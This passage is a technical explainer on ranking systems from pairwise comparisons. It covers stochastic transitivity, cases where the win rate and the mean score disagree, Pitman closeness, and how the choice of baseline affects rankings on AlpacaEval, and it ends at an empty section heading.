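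pᵢⱼ = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Three items with these means and spreads show a reversal:

| | Mean | Spread | Against A | Against B | Against C | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 3 | – | 51.3% | 57.9% | 54.6% |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 48.7% | – | 99.98% | 74.3% |
| C | −0.5 | 0.1 | 42.1% | 0.02% | – | 21.1% |

A has the highest mean, but B has the highest win rate by almost 20 percentage points. A's large spread moves all its win probabilities towards 50%, so it can't reliably beat even the weak item C. B's mean exceeds C's by less than A's does, but B and C both have small spreads, so B almost always beats C.

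Less extreme spreads can have the same effect. If the other figures stay the same, A loses first place once its spread reaches about 0.55, five and a half times that of B and C.

Noise can also help an item. If C has the spread of 3 and A has 0.1, A comes first with a win rate of 67%, but C ranks above B by 43% to 40%. C has the lowest score by half a point, but its large spread brings its record against each of the others close to even. A large spread therefore tends to lower the win rates of good items and raise those of bad ones.

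In this model, the item with the higher mean μ always wins more than half the time, whatever the spreads are, so the weak form always holds. The moderate form also always holds, because the square root in the formula behaves like a distance between the two items. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes a result by He and Natenzon that the moderate form holds exactly when the chance of winning is an increasing function of a difference in value divided by a distance. If all the spreads are equal, the distance is the same for every pair and the strong form holds too.

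The reversal also depends on which items are in the pool. With only A and B, A leads by 51.3% to 48.7%, but adding C puts B ahead. An added item cannot reverse the order of two others if the enlarged pool still meets the strong form for the ranking by base score. The pool always meets it when the judge makes no errors.

### What counting wins recovers

The strongest case for ranking items by their number of wins comes from Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*. Their guarantees place no conditions on the probabilities pᵢⱼ, not even weak transitivity. This does not contradict the counterexamples, because the ordering they set out to recover is the order of

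τᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ, with pᵢᵢ = ½

The chance that item i beats an item drawn at random from the whole pool, including itself, is ((n − 1)Wᵢ + ½)/n, where n is the number of items and Wᵢ is item i's win rate with unlimited data. This chance increases with Wᵢ, so the two always give the same order.

Shah and Wainwright assume that every pair is equally likely to be compared and that the outcomes are independent. They prove that counting wins then recovers the order of τ with high probability if the gaps between neighbouring values are large enough for the amount of data. They also prove that no other method could succeed in general with gaps smaller by more than a constant factor. The order of τ, they point out, matches the order of underlying quality whenever the chances depend on a score difference or meet the strong form. For the items with chances of 51%, 51% and 99%, the theorem guarantees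 that the count becomes more likely to put B first as the amount of data grows.

Shah and Wainwright compared counting with Spectral MLE, a method designed for the Bradley–Terry model, by simulating 500 items and trying to identify the top 125. Both methods succeeded on data from the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. They then added one item that always beat a particular quarter of the field and always lost to the rest. Counting still identified the top 125 every time, but Spectral MLE failed. Counting also did better with data that met only the strong form, and with a mixture of two groups of people who ranked the items in opposite orders. It was about 100,000 times faster.

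These simulations favour counting in one respect, because they define the correct answer by τ, the quantity that counting estimates. For instance, the two groups in the mixture share no ranking that could serve as an independent standard.

Their experiments with paid online workers are better evidence about base scores, since each task had a true answer. The workers judged which of two pairs of cities was further apart (wrong in 17% of comparisons), which of two piano notes was higher (20%) and which of two texts had more spelling mistakes (40%). In all three tasks, counting made fewer errors than Spectral MLE in picking out the top quarter of the items. However, the sets were small, with 16, 10 and 8 items, and counting was compared with only one alternative.

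### Ranking by majorities instead

If only the weak form holds, the information about the order lies in who wins each pairing, and the size of each win can mislead. An evaluator with plenty of data on every pair could therefore record only which item won the majority and treat that as an error-free comparison. If no majority is tied, counting majorities then gives the right order. In the example with A, B and C, A beats two opponents, B beats one and C beats none. (Voting theorists call this count the Copeland score. Shah and Wainwright use the name Copeland for the count of individual wins, which corresponds to what voting theorists call the Borda count.)

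With limited data, some majorities will be wrong, and they may form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, propose an estimator for this situation that chooses the ranking that agrees with the most comparisons. They call it a maximum score estimator, after a similar method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

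Suppose the evaluator collects 100 comparisons for each pair in the same example and the results match the true chances exactly. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 51 + 51 + 99 = 201 comparisons. The ranking B, A, C agrees with 49 + 51 + 99 = 199, and the other four rankings agree with fewer. The estimator therefore puts A first, while the win rate puts B first.

Zhang and Chen prove that the share of wrongly ordered pairs goes to zero as data accumulates if, for every pair of items, each rater is more likely to favour the better one. This condition extends the weak form to many raters. Raters can differ in how reliable they are, and the condition does not limit how the chances for different pairs relate to one another, but raters cannot have opposite tastes. The mixed population that could explain the snack data would violate the condition, because some members always choose fruit over chocolate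 and others always do the reverse.

They argue that the strong form is too restrictive for real data. In men's professional tennis, for example, Andy Roddick won five of his nine matches against Novak Djokovic, while Lleyton Hewitt won one of seven. If these records reflect their true chances, the strong form implies that Roddick should be at least as likely as Hewitt to beat any other player. But Roddick won one of six matches against Andre Agassi, while Hewitt won four of eight. Against Juan Martín del Potro, Roddick won one of five and Hewitt won three of five. The Bradley–Terry model ranked Roddick fifth and Hewitt eleventh, and the maximum score estimator swapped their positions.

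The example makes the objection plausible but does not prove it. Each record covers fewer than ten matches, so chance could account for much of the pattern, and the players also met at different stages of their careers. Tennis has no base score to check the rankings against, so Zhang and Chen judge them by whether they look sensible. Across all 875 players, the two methods agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.47. Simulations give clearer evidence because the order is known. In them, the maximum score estimator did much better than methods based on the strong form when only the weak form held, and slightly worse when the strong form held.

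Without assuming the strong form, finding the best ranking is computationally hard, since 20 items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. Zhang and Chen use a search procedure that worked well in their tests but may stop at a ranking that is not the best one. The result is also only an order, without strengths that could predict how often one item would beat another. Shah and colleagues show that if an evaluator knows only that the weak or moderate form holds, the win probabilities are, in the worst case, almost as hard to estimate as with no assumption at all.

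The estimator also depends on close pairings that have little effect on the win rate. If A has a true 51% chance of beating B and they are compared 100 times, A would win fewer than half of the comparisons about 38% of the time, and the estimator would then put B ahead of A. The count of wins would wrongly put B first almost every time. In this example, the estimator is usually right, but its order is less stable across repeated samples.

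The better method therefore depends on which form of transitivity the comparisons satisfy, which evaluators seldom know. A test that fails to find violations does not show there are none. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, gives a way to gather positive evidence for the weak form but leaves a matching test for the strong form to future work. Until one exists, an evaluator with a full round robin can compute both rankings and look for pairs that the two order differently, such as M&M's and Fruit Snacks. For those pairs, the win-rate order depends on results against other opponents, and the evaluator should not treat it as evidence about quality without reason to believe the strong form holds.

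## Averaging over prompts: when the win rate and the mean score disagree

The reversals in the previous section came from a judge's random errors, but when two systems' results are averaged over prompts, a reversal can occur without any errors. Suppose the judge always prefers the better response, and two systems, A and B, answer the same ten prompts. A is better by 1 point on nine prompts and worse by 20 points on the tenth. A's win rate is 90%, but its mean score is 1.1 points lower than B's, because (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1.

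The conflict occurs over a wide range of shares of bad prompts. If A loses by 20 points on a share q of prompts and wins by 1 point on the rest, its mean lead is (1 − q) − 20q = 1 − 21q. This lead turns negative once q passes 1/21, or about 4.8%, but A keeps the higher win rate until q reaches 50%, so the mean and the win rate give opposite orders for every q between 4.8% and 50%.

### The average difference and the median difference

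Let D be A's score minus B's score on a random prompt. A has the higher mean score when the average of D is above zero, and the higher win rate when more prompts have a positive D than a negative D.

Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Better than Average*, compared these two rules and a third, the median score, as ways to rank systems that write or translate text. They assume that each system has a true strength and call a rule consistent if it puts the stronger system first. Their Proposition 1 gives the condition for each rule when A is the stronger system:

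- The mean is consistent if and only if A's mean score is higher than B's.
- The median is consistent if and only if A's median score is higher than B's.
- The Bradley–Terry model is consistent if and only if the median of the differences is above zero.

With two systems, the Bradley–Terry model gives the higher rating to the one that wins more comparisons, so the third condition is about win rates. The first two conditions hold by definition. The proof of the third uses the fact that if the median difference is above zero, A scores higher on more than half of the prompts.

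That step can fail when there are ties. If five prompts give differences of −1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, the median is zero, but A has two wins and one loss, so it leads 60% to 40% when ties count as half a win. The step can also fail when the number of prompts is even. Differences of −1, −1, 2 and 2 have a median of 0.5, but each system wins twice. A's win rate is above 50% exactly when A scores higher on more prompts than it scores lower. Still, the median difference and the win rate never favour opposite systems, so the proposition is right in substance. In the opening example, the mean difference is −1.1 and the median difference is 1.

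The difference between two means always equals the mean of the differences, but the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences. Suppose A scores 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts and B scores 2, 3 and 1. Both systems have the same set of scores, so any summary computed from each set separately, such as the mean or median, is the same for both. But B wins on two of the three prompts.

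A third system, C, with scores of 3, 1 and 2 beats B on two prompts and loses to A on two. An error-free judge can therefore produce a cycle among systems, which is impossible among single items. (Peyrard and colleagues use this example to show that adding C to a Bradley–Terry fit makes all three systems equal. They print C's scores as 3, 2 and 1, which would leave B ahead of A. The order 3, 1, 2 gives the result they describe.)

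### Conditions that rule out a conflict

In the simplest case, pass/fail scoring, the win rate and the mean score rank systems the same way because every win is by the same margin. If ties count as half a win, A's win rate over B is ½ plus half the difference in their pass rates. In a round robin, a system's average win rate is also linear in its pass rate. For example, three systems that pass 80%, 70% and 30% of prompts have average win rates of 65%, 57.5% and 27.5%.

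With finer scores, the two rules agree on a pair of systems if the differences are symmetric. Suppose D is symmetric about a centre m, so that values of m + t and m − t are equally likely for every t. The mean of D is then m. If m is positive, reflecting the distribution about m turns the values below 0 into values above 2m, so P(D < 0) = P(D > 2m). It follows that

P(D > 0) − P(D < 0) = P(0 < D ≤ 2m) ≥ 0

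A's win rate with half credit is ½ + ½P(0 < D ≤ 2m). It is never below 50%, and it exceeds 50% if D has a positive probability of falling in that range. If m is zero, both rules give a tie. The two rules differ only in cases such as D = 12 or D = −10 with equal probability, where A leads by one point on average but its win rate is exactly 50%.

In a round robin of three or more systems, win rates can order the systems differently from mean scores even when every pairwise score difference is symmetric. In the previous section's example with three normal distributions, the item with the highest mean had only the second-highest win rate. A perfect judge would produce the same win rates if each distribution described how one system's scores vary over prompts, independently of the other systems, and every score difference would then be symmetric.

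This problem disappears under the stronger assumption that each score is the sum of the system's overall level, the prompt's difficulty and some noise. The difficulty must be the same for every system, and the noise must be independent and have the same distribution for all of them. Difficulty then cancels when the judge compares two responses to the same prompt, so the chance of winning depends only on the difference in level. Models of this kind guarantee strong stochastic transitivity, so round-robin win rates rank the systems in the same order as their mean scores. The assumption fails when systems have specialities, because a prompt that is hard for one system can be easy for another.

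### Stochastic dominance, and what pairing does to it

System A has *first-order stochastic dominance* over system B if, for every score threshold, A is at least as likely as B to reach it, and for some threshold A is more likely. A then has a higher mean score than B. For any function that never falls as the score rises, the function's average over A's scores is at least as high as its average over B's.

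This settles the order of win rates if the evaluator draws the scores independently, which means comparing A's response to one random prompt with B's response to another. For any system K, let W_K(s) be the chance that a score of s beats a random score from K, with half credit for a tie. W_K never falls as s rises, and A's win rate against K is the average of W_K over A's scores. Dominance therefore gives

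E[W_K(Q_A)] ≥ E[W_K(Q_B)]

where Q_A and Q_B are random scores from A and B. If K is a third opponent, A does at least as well against it as B does. If K is B itself, the right-hand side is B's win rate against an independent copy of itself, which is 50%, so A wins at least half of its comparisons with B. (With a finite set of prompts, A wins strictly more than half.) Strong stochastic transitivity holds, and A ranks above B in a round robin with any set of opponents.

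Real evaluations almost never compare responses in this way, because it makes little sense to ask whether a sonnet answers its prompt better than a bug fix answers another. Evaluators pair the responses by prompt, and dominance then guarantees nothing about the win rate:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

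B dominates A because its lowest, middle and highest scores are each 0.1 above A's. But A wins on prompts 1 and 2, so its win rate is 67%. If the evaluator instead compared every score of A with every score of B, B would win six of the nine comparisons, a win rate of 67%.

More prompts can make the conflict worse. Suppose B scores 1.1, 2.1, ..., 100.1 on a hundred prompts, while A scores 2, 3, ..., 100 on the first 99 and 1 on the last. B's score distribution still dominates A's, but A wins 99% of the comparisons. When responses are paired, dominance has to hold prompt by prompt to rule out this conflict. If one system scores at least as high as another on every prompt and higher on some, it leads on both the mean and the win rate.

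### Averaging the chance of beating a baseline

The same problem arises when each system is compared with a baseline whose responses vary from run to run. On any single prompt, a response with a higher score is more likely to beat the baseline. But this probability usually does not rise linearly with the score, so the system with the higher mean score across prompts can have the lower win rate.

Suppose the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance of winning on each prompt, with a response's score as its strength. Two systems answer two prompts:

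| | Lead on prompt 1 | Lead on prompt 2 | Mean lead | Chance on prompt 1 | Chance on prompt 2 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| B | 6 | −1 | 2.5 | 99.8% | 26.9% | 63.3% |

On each prompt, the system with the higher score is more likely to win. Yet B has a higher mean score than A and a win rate 25 percentage points lower. On prompt 1, B scores four points higher, but this raises its chance of winning by only 12 percentage points because A was already winning most of the time. On prompt 2, B scores three points lower, which reduces its chance by 61 percentage points.

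The orders would agree if the curve were a straight line with the same slope on every prompt. That is roughly true when all the responses are close to the baseline in quality. If the baseline always gives the same response and the judge never errs, the curve becomes a step from 0 to 1, and the size of a lead has no effect on the win rate.

An evaluator who knows the chance p of winning on each prompt can undo the curve by converting each p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), before averaging. In the example, this gives the mean leads, 2.0 for A and 2.5 for B. The conversion is rarely practical because p has to be estimated. With one comparison per prompt, the observed win rate is 0 or 1, and its logit is infinite. It would take hundreds of comparisons on a prompt to tell a chance of 99.8% from one of 99%.

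### How often the orders differ in practice

Peyrard and colleagues looked for these reversals in 296 evaluation setups from machine translation, summarisation, image captioning and dialogue. In each setup, one automatic metric scored a group of systems on a shared test set. The data covered 18 metrics and 73,471 pairs of systems.

| Rules compared | Pairs in a different order | Different top system | Different top three |
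|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and Bradley–Terry | 9% | 40% | 49% |
| Median and Bradley–Terry | 9% | 41% | 55% |
| Mean and median | 4% | 18% | 30% |

According to the paper's abstract, the top system differs between rules in about 30% of setups. That figure may be an average over the three rows, which is 33%. The figure for the mean against Bradley–Terry is 40%.

Larger test sets reduced the disagreement, but it levelled off at about 10% of pairs, so sampling error explains only part of it. The disagreement also varied widely between datasets. All three rules chose the same winner in the TAC-09 summarisation data, which covers 55 systems. On a set of 40,504 images, the mean and Bradley–Terry always chose different winners when the captions were scored with BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference text. With the related metric ROUGE, they chose different winners only 3%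 of the time.

The 9% figure probably overstates how often the order changes in a way that matters, because many of the systems were close to each other. The difference was significant in only 41% of pairs under a paired t-test, which compares means, and in 35% under the sign test, which corresponds to the win rate. Peyrard and colleagues also left ties out of their fit, so the tie rule could account for some reversals. Methods based on wins also disagreed with each other. Elo ratings, which depend on the order of the comparisons, differed from Bradley–Terry on 16% of pairs, more than the mean did.

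The re-analysis compares rankings only with one another, so it cannot establish which ranking was right. Peyrard and colleagues therefore used 2,880 simulated evaluations in which they set the systems' true strengths themselves. Bradley–Terry remained reliable when the data contained outliers, while the mean did worse. But they created the outliers by randomly shuffling the systems' scores on up to 2.5% of prompts. These outliers carry no information about quality, so a rule that gives them less weight is bound to do well. Other outliers do carry such information, such as a translation that reverses the meaning of a contract.

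### Small wins and large losses

Forecasting offers a case where the scores are real errors and not the output of a text metric. In fev-bench, the benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur and colleagues rank 21 models both by win rate and by skill score. Their results for probabilistic forecasts include this reversal:

| Model | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoETS | 33.0% | −26.8% |
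| LightGBM | 31.8% | 21.0% |
| Seasonal Naive | 19.6% | 0.0% |

AutoETS is an automated statistical method, LightGBM uses decision trees, and Seasonal Naive, the baseline, repeats the values from the last season. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean, over tasks, of the ratio of a model's error to the baseline's, with each ratio limited to between 0.01 and 100. When every ratio is within those limits, ranking models by skill score is the same as ranking them by the mean logarithm of their errors. By this geometric mean, AutoETS's errors are 27% larger than the baseline's, and LightGBM's are 21% smaller.

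A few very bad tasks could explain the gap. About ten tasks at the hundredfold limit would be enough if AutoETS matched LightGBM on average on the rest. The three tasks that AutoETS failed to finish in time cannot be the cause, because failed runs count as ties with the baseline.

AutoETS leads LightGBM in win rate by only 1.2 points, and on a representative subset of 20 tasks LightGBM leads by 35.5% to 32.2%. LightGBM also leads on both measures when the models give single-valued forecasts. The reversal between AutoETS and Seasonal Naive is more robust, since it appears in both the full set and the subset. In the full probabilistic results, 12 of the 210 pairs of models (about 6%) have opposite orders under the two measures.

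Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, found a more extreme case among nine models that detect toxic comments. Each model gave a number between 0 and 1, and the model whose number was closer to the correct label won the comparison. One model, XGBoost, gave only 0 or 1. When the correct label was 1 and XGBoost answered 1, it beat a rival that answered 0.97 by only 0.03, but when it was wrong, it could lose by almost a full point. XGBoost had the lowest accuracy of the nine, at 75.4%, but the highest Bradley–Terry score.

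Levtsov and Ustalov then rounded every model's output to 0 or 1, which made the scoring pass/fail. The rank correlation between Bradley–Terry scores and accuracy rose from −0.23 to 0.93, although 88% of the comparisons were now ties. The accuracy figures are approximate because the correct labels in this test were decided by a majority vote of the models, but the change in XGBoost's rank follows directly from how the comparison works.

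They also tested what happens when a good system occasionally fails badly. They took six text generators, added long random strings to 5% of each one's outputs and ranked the damaged copies alongside the originals. The damaged copy of the language model LLaMA came last of the twelve by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to reach the correct text, but eighth by Bradley–Terry, ahead of two undamaged systems. Part of this contrast comes from the choice of metric, because the damage also hardly changed the average chrF score, which measures shared character sequences.

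Levtsov and Ustalov conclude that average scores give more reliable rankings overall but can underrate strong models that make rare, large errors. Whether these models are underrated depends on how much the errors matter to the user. Levtsov and Ustalov accept that a 5% error rate can be a substantial difference and recommend using several metrics.

### The argument that the win rate is the proper target

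Peyrard and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with Bradley–Terry, and do not regard the win rate as an approximation to the mean. They argue that for the mean to be right and the win rate wrong, the better system must do worse on most of the prompts. In their view, an evaluator who believes this does not trust the test and should improve the metric or the prompts instead.

They apply the same reasoning to a test with many easy prompts and a few hard ones. If A is slightly worse on the easy prompts and much better on the hard ones, Bradley–Terry ranks A lower. They argue that if hard prompts matter more, most of the test's prompts should be hard.

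The win rate also has the advantage that, unlike the mean, it does not depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose one system scores 4 and 4 on two prompts, and another scores 1 and 9. The second has the higher mean, 5 against 4. On a log scale the first has the higher mean, because its geometric mean is 4 and the other's is 3. Each system wins one prompt on either scale. For a metric such as BLEU, which has no natural unit, it is hard to say which of the two averages is correct.

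In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) formalize the case for win rates. They assume the evaluator sees only preferences between responses, and they ask for two properties.

*Preference-consistency* requires that, with one prompt, one response from the model and one from its opponent, the evaluation is a strictly increasing function h of the chance that the judge prefers the model's response. *Prevalence-consistency* requires the evaluation to weight cases by how often they occur. If a model behaves like model 1 70% of the time and like model 2 the other 30%, its evaluation must be 70% of model 1's plus 30% of model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

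Only one family of evaluations is both prevalence-consistent and preference-consistent. Any evaluation can be broken down into single cases, each with one prompt and two responses. Prevalence-consistency makes the total score a weighted average over those cases, and preference-consistency makes the score for each case h(p), where p is the chance of winning that case. Zhang and Ranganath call the resulting average an *h-win rate*. The ordinary win rate is the h-win rate with h(p) = p.

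The theorem does not single out the ordinary win rate, because it allows any increasing h. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds and h is the logit, the h-win rate equals the system's mean score minus the opponent's, as Zhang and Ranganath point out. In the earlier example with the baseline, the ordinary win rate ranks A first and the logit version ranks B first, and both satisfy the two axioms. The axioms therefore do not determine whether to use the mean or the win rate, though they do exclude some evaluations, such as accuracy on a fixed set of response pairs that the model would rarely produce.

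Zhang and Ranganath also show that under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best possible model for every choice of h is the one that gives a top-scoring response to every prompt. The choice of h therefore matters only when ranking imperfect models, as leaderboards do.

### Why rare large failures should count

The main objection to the win rate is that how often a case occurs doesn't determine how much it matters. A test set that represents real use should contain rare cases at their real frequency. In the opening example, an evaluator could make the win rate agree with the mean by raising the share of bad prompts from 10% to more than 50%, but the test set would then overstate how often users encounter them.

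The evaluator could instead keep the prompts as they are and give more weight to those where the scores differ more. If each comparison is weighted by the size of the difference between the two scores, weighted wins minus weighted losses equal the sum of the score differences. Peyrard and colleagues' remedy, applied prompt by prompt, therefore gives the same ordering as the mean score.

Which summary is more useful also depends on how many times someone will use the system. In the opening example, a person with one question has a 90% chance of getting a better answer from A. A company that handles a thousand similar questions can expect a total about 1,100 points lower with A than with B, and is very unlikely to get a higher total with A. Over many uses, the total is close to the number of uses times the mean score, whatever the win rate.

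This argument applies only when scores measure something like harm or benefit, in units that can be added. Forecast errors often meet this condition, but a judge's ratings from 1 to 10 may not. A narrow scale also limits how far the two rules can diverge. If scores run from 0 to 10, a system that wins 90% of prompts can trail by at most one point on average. But a mildly poor answer and a catastrophic one get nearly the same score on such a scale, so the mean rating, like the win rate, can understate rare failures.

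### The older debate over Pitman closeness

Statisticians have argued about the same choice since 1937, when E. J. G. Pitman proposed a way to compare two estimators, which are formulas for estimating an unknown quantity from data. Under his criterion, the better estimator is the one closer to the true value more than half the time. Each possible sample of data corresponds to a prompt, and the estimator with the smaller error on that sample wins. The usual alternative is to compare mean squared errors, which correspond to mean scores.

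The criterion had two problems familiar to users of win rates, ties and cycles. *A unified study for estimation of order restricted location/scale parameters* (2022) explains that Pitman's original version made no allowance for samples on which the two estimators coincide. Later statisticians amended it to deal with these ties. Pitman also knew that the criterion could produce cycles. *Pitman closest equivariant estimators under multivariate scale and location–scale models* (2026) constructs a cycle of three estimators of several quantities at once, each closer than the one before, so none is the best of its class.

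Estimating a variance provides a worked case of the conflict with the mean. Given n observations from a normal distribution, a statistician adds up the squared deviations from the sample mean and divides by some number. Dividing by n + 1 gives a lower mean squared error than dividing by n. But Yatracos (2011), in *Pitman’s Closeness Criterion and Shrinkage Estimates of the Variance and the S.D*, calculates that dividing by n is usually closer to the truth:

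| Observations | Chance that dividing by n is closer than dividing by n + 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 15 | 65% |
| 50 | 59% |

The sum of squares is occasionally far too large. Dividing it by n + 1 instead of n reduces these rare overestimates but makes the estimate slightly worse in most samples. With five observations, it lowers the mean squared error by about 7% but gives the worse estimate three times out of four.

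The dispute peaked in 1993, when Robert, Hwang and Strawderman argued in *Is Pitman Closeness a Reasonable Criterion* that statisticians should use the criterion "very cautiously, if ever". They objected to the cycles and to conflicts with decision theory, which ranks estimators by their expected loss. According to Yatracos, they also complained that the criterion can depend on a set of samples with a probability only slightly above 50%.

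The statistician C. R. Rao replied by changing the numbers in one of their examples. In his version, the first estimator was closer with probability 1 − 10⁻²³, although the second still had the lower expected loss. Rao wrote that "a shrewd businessman may prefer" the first. Comparing means can therefore also give an unreasonable ranking, when the ranking depends on an event that will never happen in practice. This concern is weaker for a widely used language model, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses would occur about a thousand times in ten million.

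Rao wanted to keep closeness as one criterion among several, except perhaps where the customer has a definite loss function. *Mean likelihood estimators* (2016) similarly prefers the mean squared error or another measure of expected loss when errors have an economic cost. The same rule is workable for ranking systems. An evaluator should rank by the mean when the scores measure a real cost. If the scores have no meaningful unit, there is better reason to use the win rate, but the evaluator should still look at the largest losses.

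An evaluator who has the scores can compute both the win rate and the mean score and plot the score differences between two systems, as a tool released by Peyrard and colleagues does. A long tail on one side suggests that the two measures may rank the systems differently. An evaluator who has only the judge's choices needs a separate count of severe failures.

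## Choosing the opponents: one baseline, a round robin or an uneven schedule

An evaluator with many systems also has to decide which of them to compare. Most of the results so far assumed a full round robin, where the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of systems. The evaluator can make fewer comparisons by comparing every system with one baseline, or by comparing each system with some opponents more often than others. Either choice can change the ranking even if the judge, the prompts and the responses stay the same.

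### When a single baseline keeps the order

With opponent k as the baseline, the win rate of system i is pᵢₖ, its chance of beating k. If the ranking by base score satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, a better system i does at least as well as a worse system j against any other opponent, so pᵢₖ ≥ pⱼₖ. The inequality also holds when i or j is itself the baseline, which gets a win rate of 50% by convention. With unlimited data, therefore, no choice of baseline can put two systems in the wrong order.

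The weaker forms of transitivity give no such guarantee. In an earlier example, A was the best system and C the worst, A beat each of the others 51% of the time, and B beat C 99% of the time. The three possible baselines give three different rankings:

| Baseline | A | B | C | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 49% | 49% | A, then B and C tied |
| B | 51% | 50% | 1% | A, B, C |
| C | 51% | 99% | 50% | B, A, C |

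Only baseline B gives the correct order. A round robin among the three wrongly puts B first, so one well-chosen baseline does better here than the round robin. But an evaluator who doesn't already know the order can't tell which baseline to choose.

Systems with different specialities can cause the same problem even with a perfect judge. In the previous section's cycle of three systems with equal mean scores, B ranks first when A is the baseline, C ranks first when B is, and A ranks first when C is, each time with a win rate of 67%.

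### How an extreme baseline hides a difference

The strong form rules out reversals but allows ties and near-ties. With single items and an error-free judge, every item above the baseline has a win rate of 100% and every item below it has a win rate of 0%, so the win rates split the items into two groups but don't order the items within each group. Random error and averaging over prompts reduce this effect, but when the baseline is much better or worse than the systems being tested, their win rates are still close together.

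Two systems with Bradley–Terry strengths of 0 and 0.2 win 47.5% and 52.5% of the time against a baseline with a strength of 0.1, a difference of 5 percentage points. Against a baseline with a strength of 4, they win 1.80% and 2.19%, a difference of 0.39 points.

To see what this costs, let p₁ and p₂ be the two win rates and n the number of comparisons per system. If the comparisons are independent, the difference between the observed win rates has a standard error of √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n). Setting the true difference equal to 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, gives

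n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For the baseline at 0.1, this is 3.84 × (0.2494 + 0.2494)/0.04996², or about 770. For the baseline at 4, it is 3.84 × (0.01766 + 0.02140)/0.003895², or about 9,900.

| Strength of baseline | Win rates of the two systems | Difference in points | Comparisons per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% and 52.5% | 5.0 | 770 |
| 1 | 26.9% and 31.0% | 4.1 | 930 |
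| 2 | 11.9% and 14.2% | 2.3 | 1,700 |
| 3 | 4.7% and 5.7% | 1.0 | 3,900 |
| 4 | 1.8% and 2.2% | 0.4 | 9,900 |

(With this many comparisons, the observed difference is significant only about half the time. Raising that to 80% roughly doubles every figure in the last column.)

For a small gap in strength between two systems, the difference in their win rates against the baseline is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is their approximate win rate, and so is the variance of each comparison. The number of comparisons needed is therefore proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is smallest when the systems beat the baseline half the time. A baseline one unit of strength away needs only a fifth more comparisons than an evenly matched one, but a baseline four units away needs thirteen times as many.

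A very weak baseline separates systems as poorly as a very strong one, because win rates of 98.2% and 97.8% are as hard to tell apart as 1.8% and 2.2%. A baseline that starts in the middle of the field also falls towards the bottom as stronger systems are added, so if it is never replaced, win rates against it gradually stop separating the best systems.

### Changing the baseline on AlpacaEval

Xu and colleagues measured how much the baseline matters on AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare every pair of 20 models. They presented each pair in both orders so that a preference for one position would largely cancel, and the judge gave a probability instead of a plain choice.

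They first checked single instructions for cycles and other inconsistent preferences. They chose four triples of models, some with large gaps in ability and some with small ones, and measured the share of instructions on which the judge's three preferences were inconsistent with each other. They treated a probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

| Gap between first and second, second and third | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
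|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large, small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small, large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small, small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Most of these cases involve a tie. Without the tie band, the shares fall to 0.25–2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25–2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering made it less sensitive to the order of the responses, but raised the number of inconsistent instructions in the closest triple from 68 to 153.

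When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models. When they used a single call in a random order for each comparison, they found a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

The rankings still changed with the baseline. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models held the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. Xu and colleagues attribute this to intransitive preferences. The absence of cycles doesn't contradict them, since strong transitivity can fail without a cycle. But some of the changes probably come from chance. With 805 instructions, a win rate can have a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, which is enough to swap neighbouring models.

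One of their examples also shows that results can depart from the Bradley–Terry model without threatening the order. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% against the other, but GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo beat it 72% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model would require those last two rates to be equal. The three figures still meet the strong form, so using any of the three models as the baseline would not reverse the order of the other two.

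A full round robin brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, rose from 0.632 to 0.684 on the raw preferences. After an adjustment for response length, it rose from 0.821 to 0.863. Among 190 pairs of models, these figures correspond to the following numbers of disagreements with Arena:

| | One baseline | Round robin |
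|---|---|---|
| Raw preferences | 35 | 30 |
| Adjusted for length | 17 | 13 |

The round robin therefore removed four or five disagreements but required ten times as many pairings. Adjusting for length removed 17 or 18 and required no new comparisons. On this benchmark, the judge's bias toward long responses caused far more disagreements than the choice of opponents did.

### Intransitivity in newer judges

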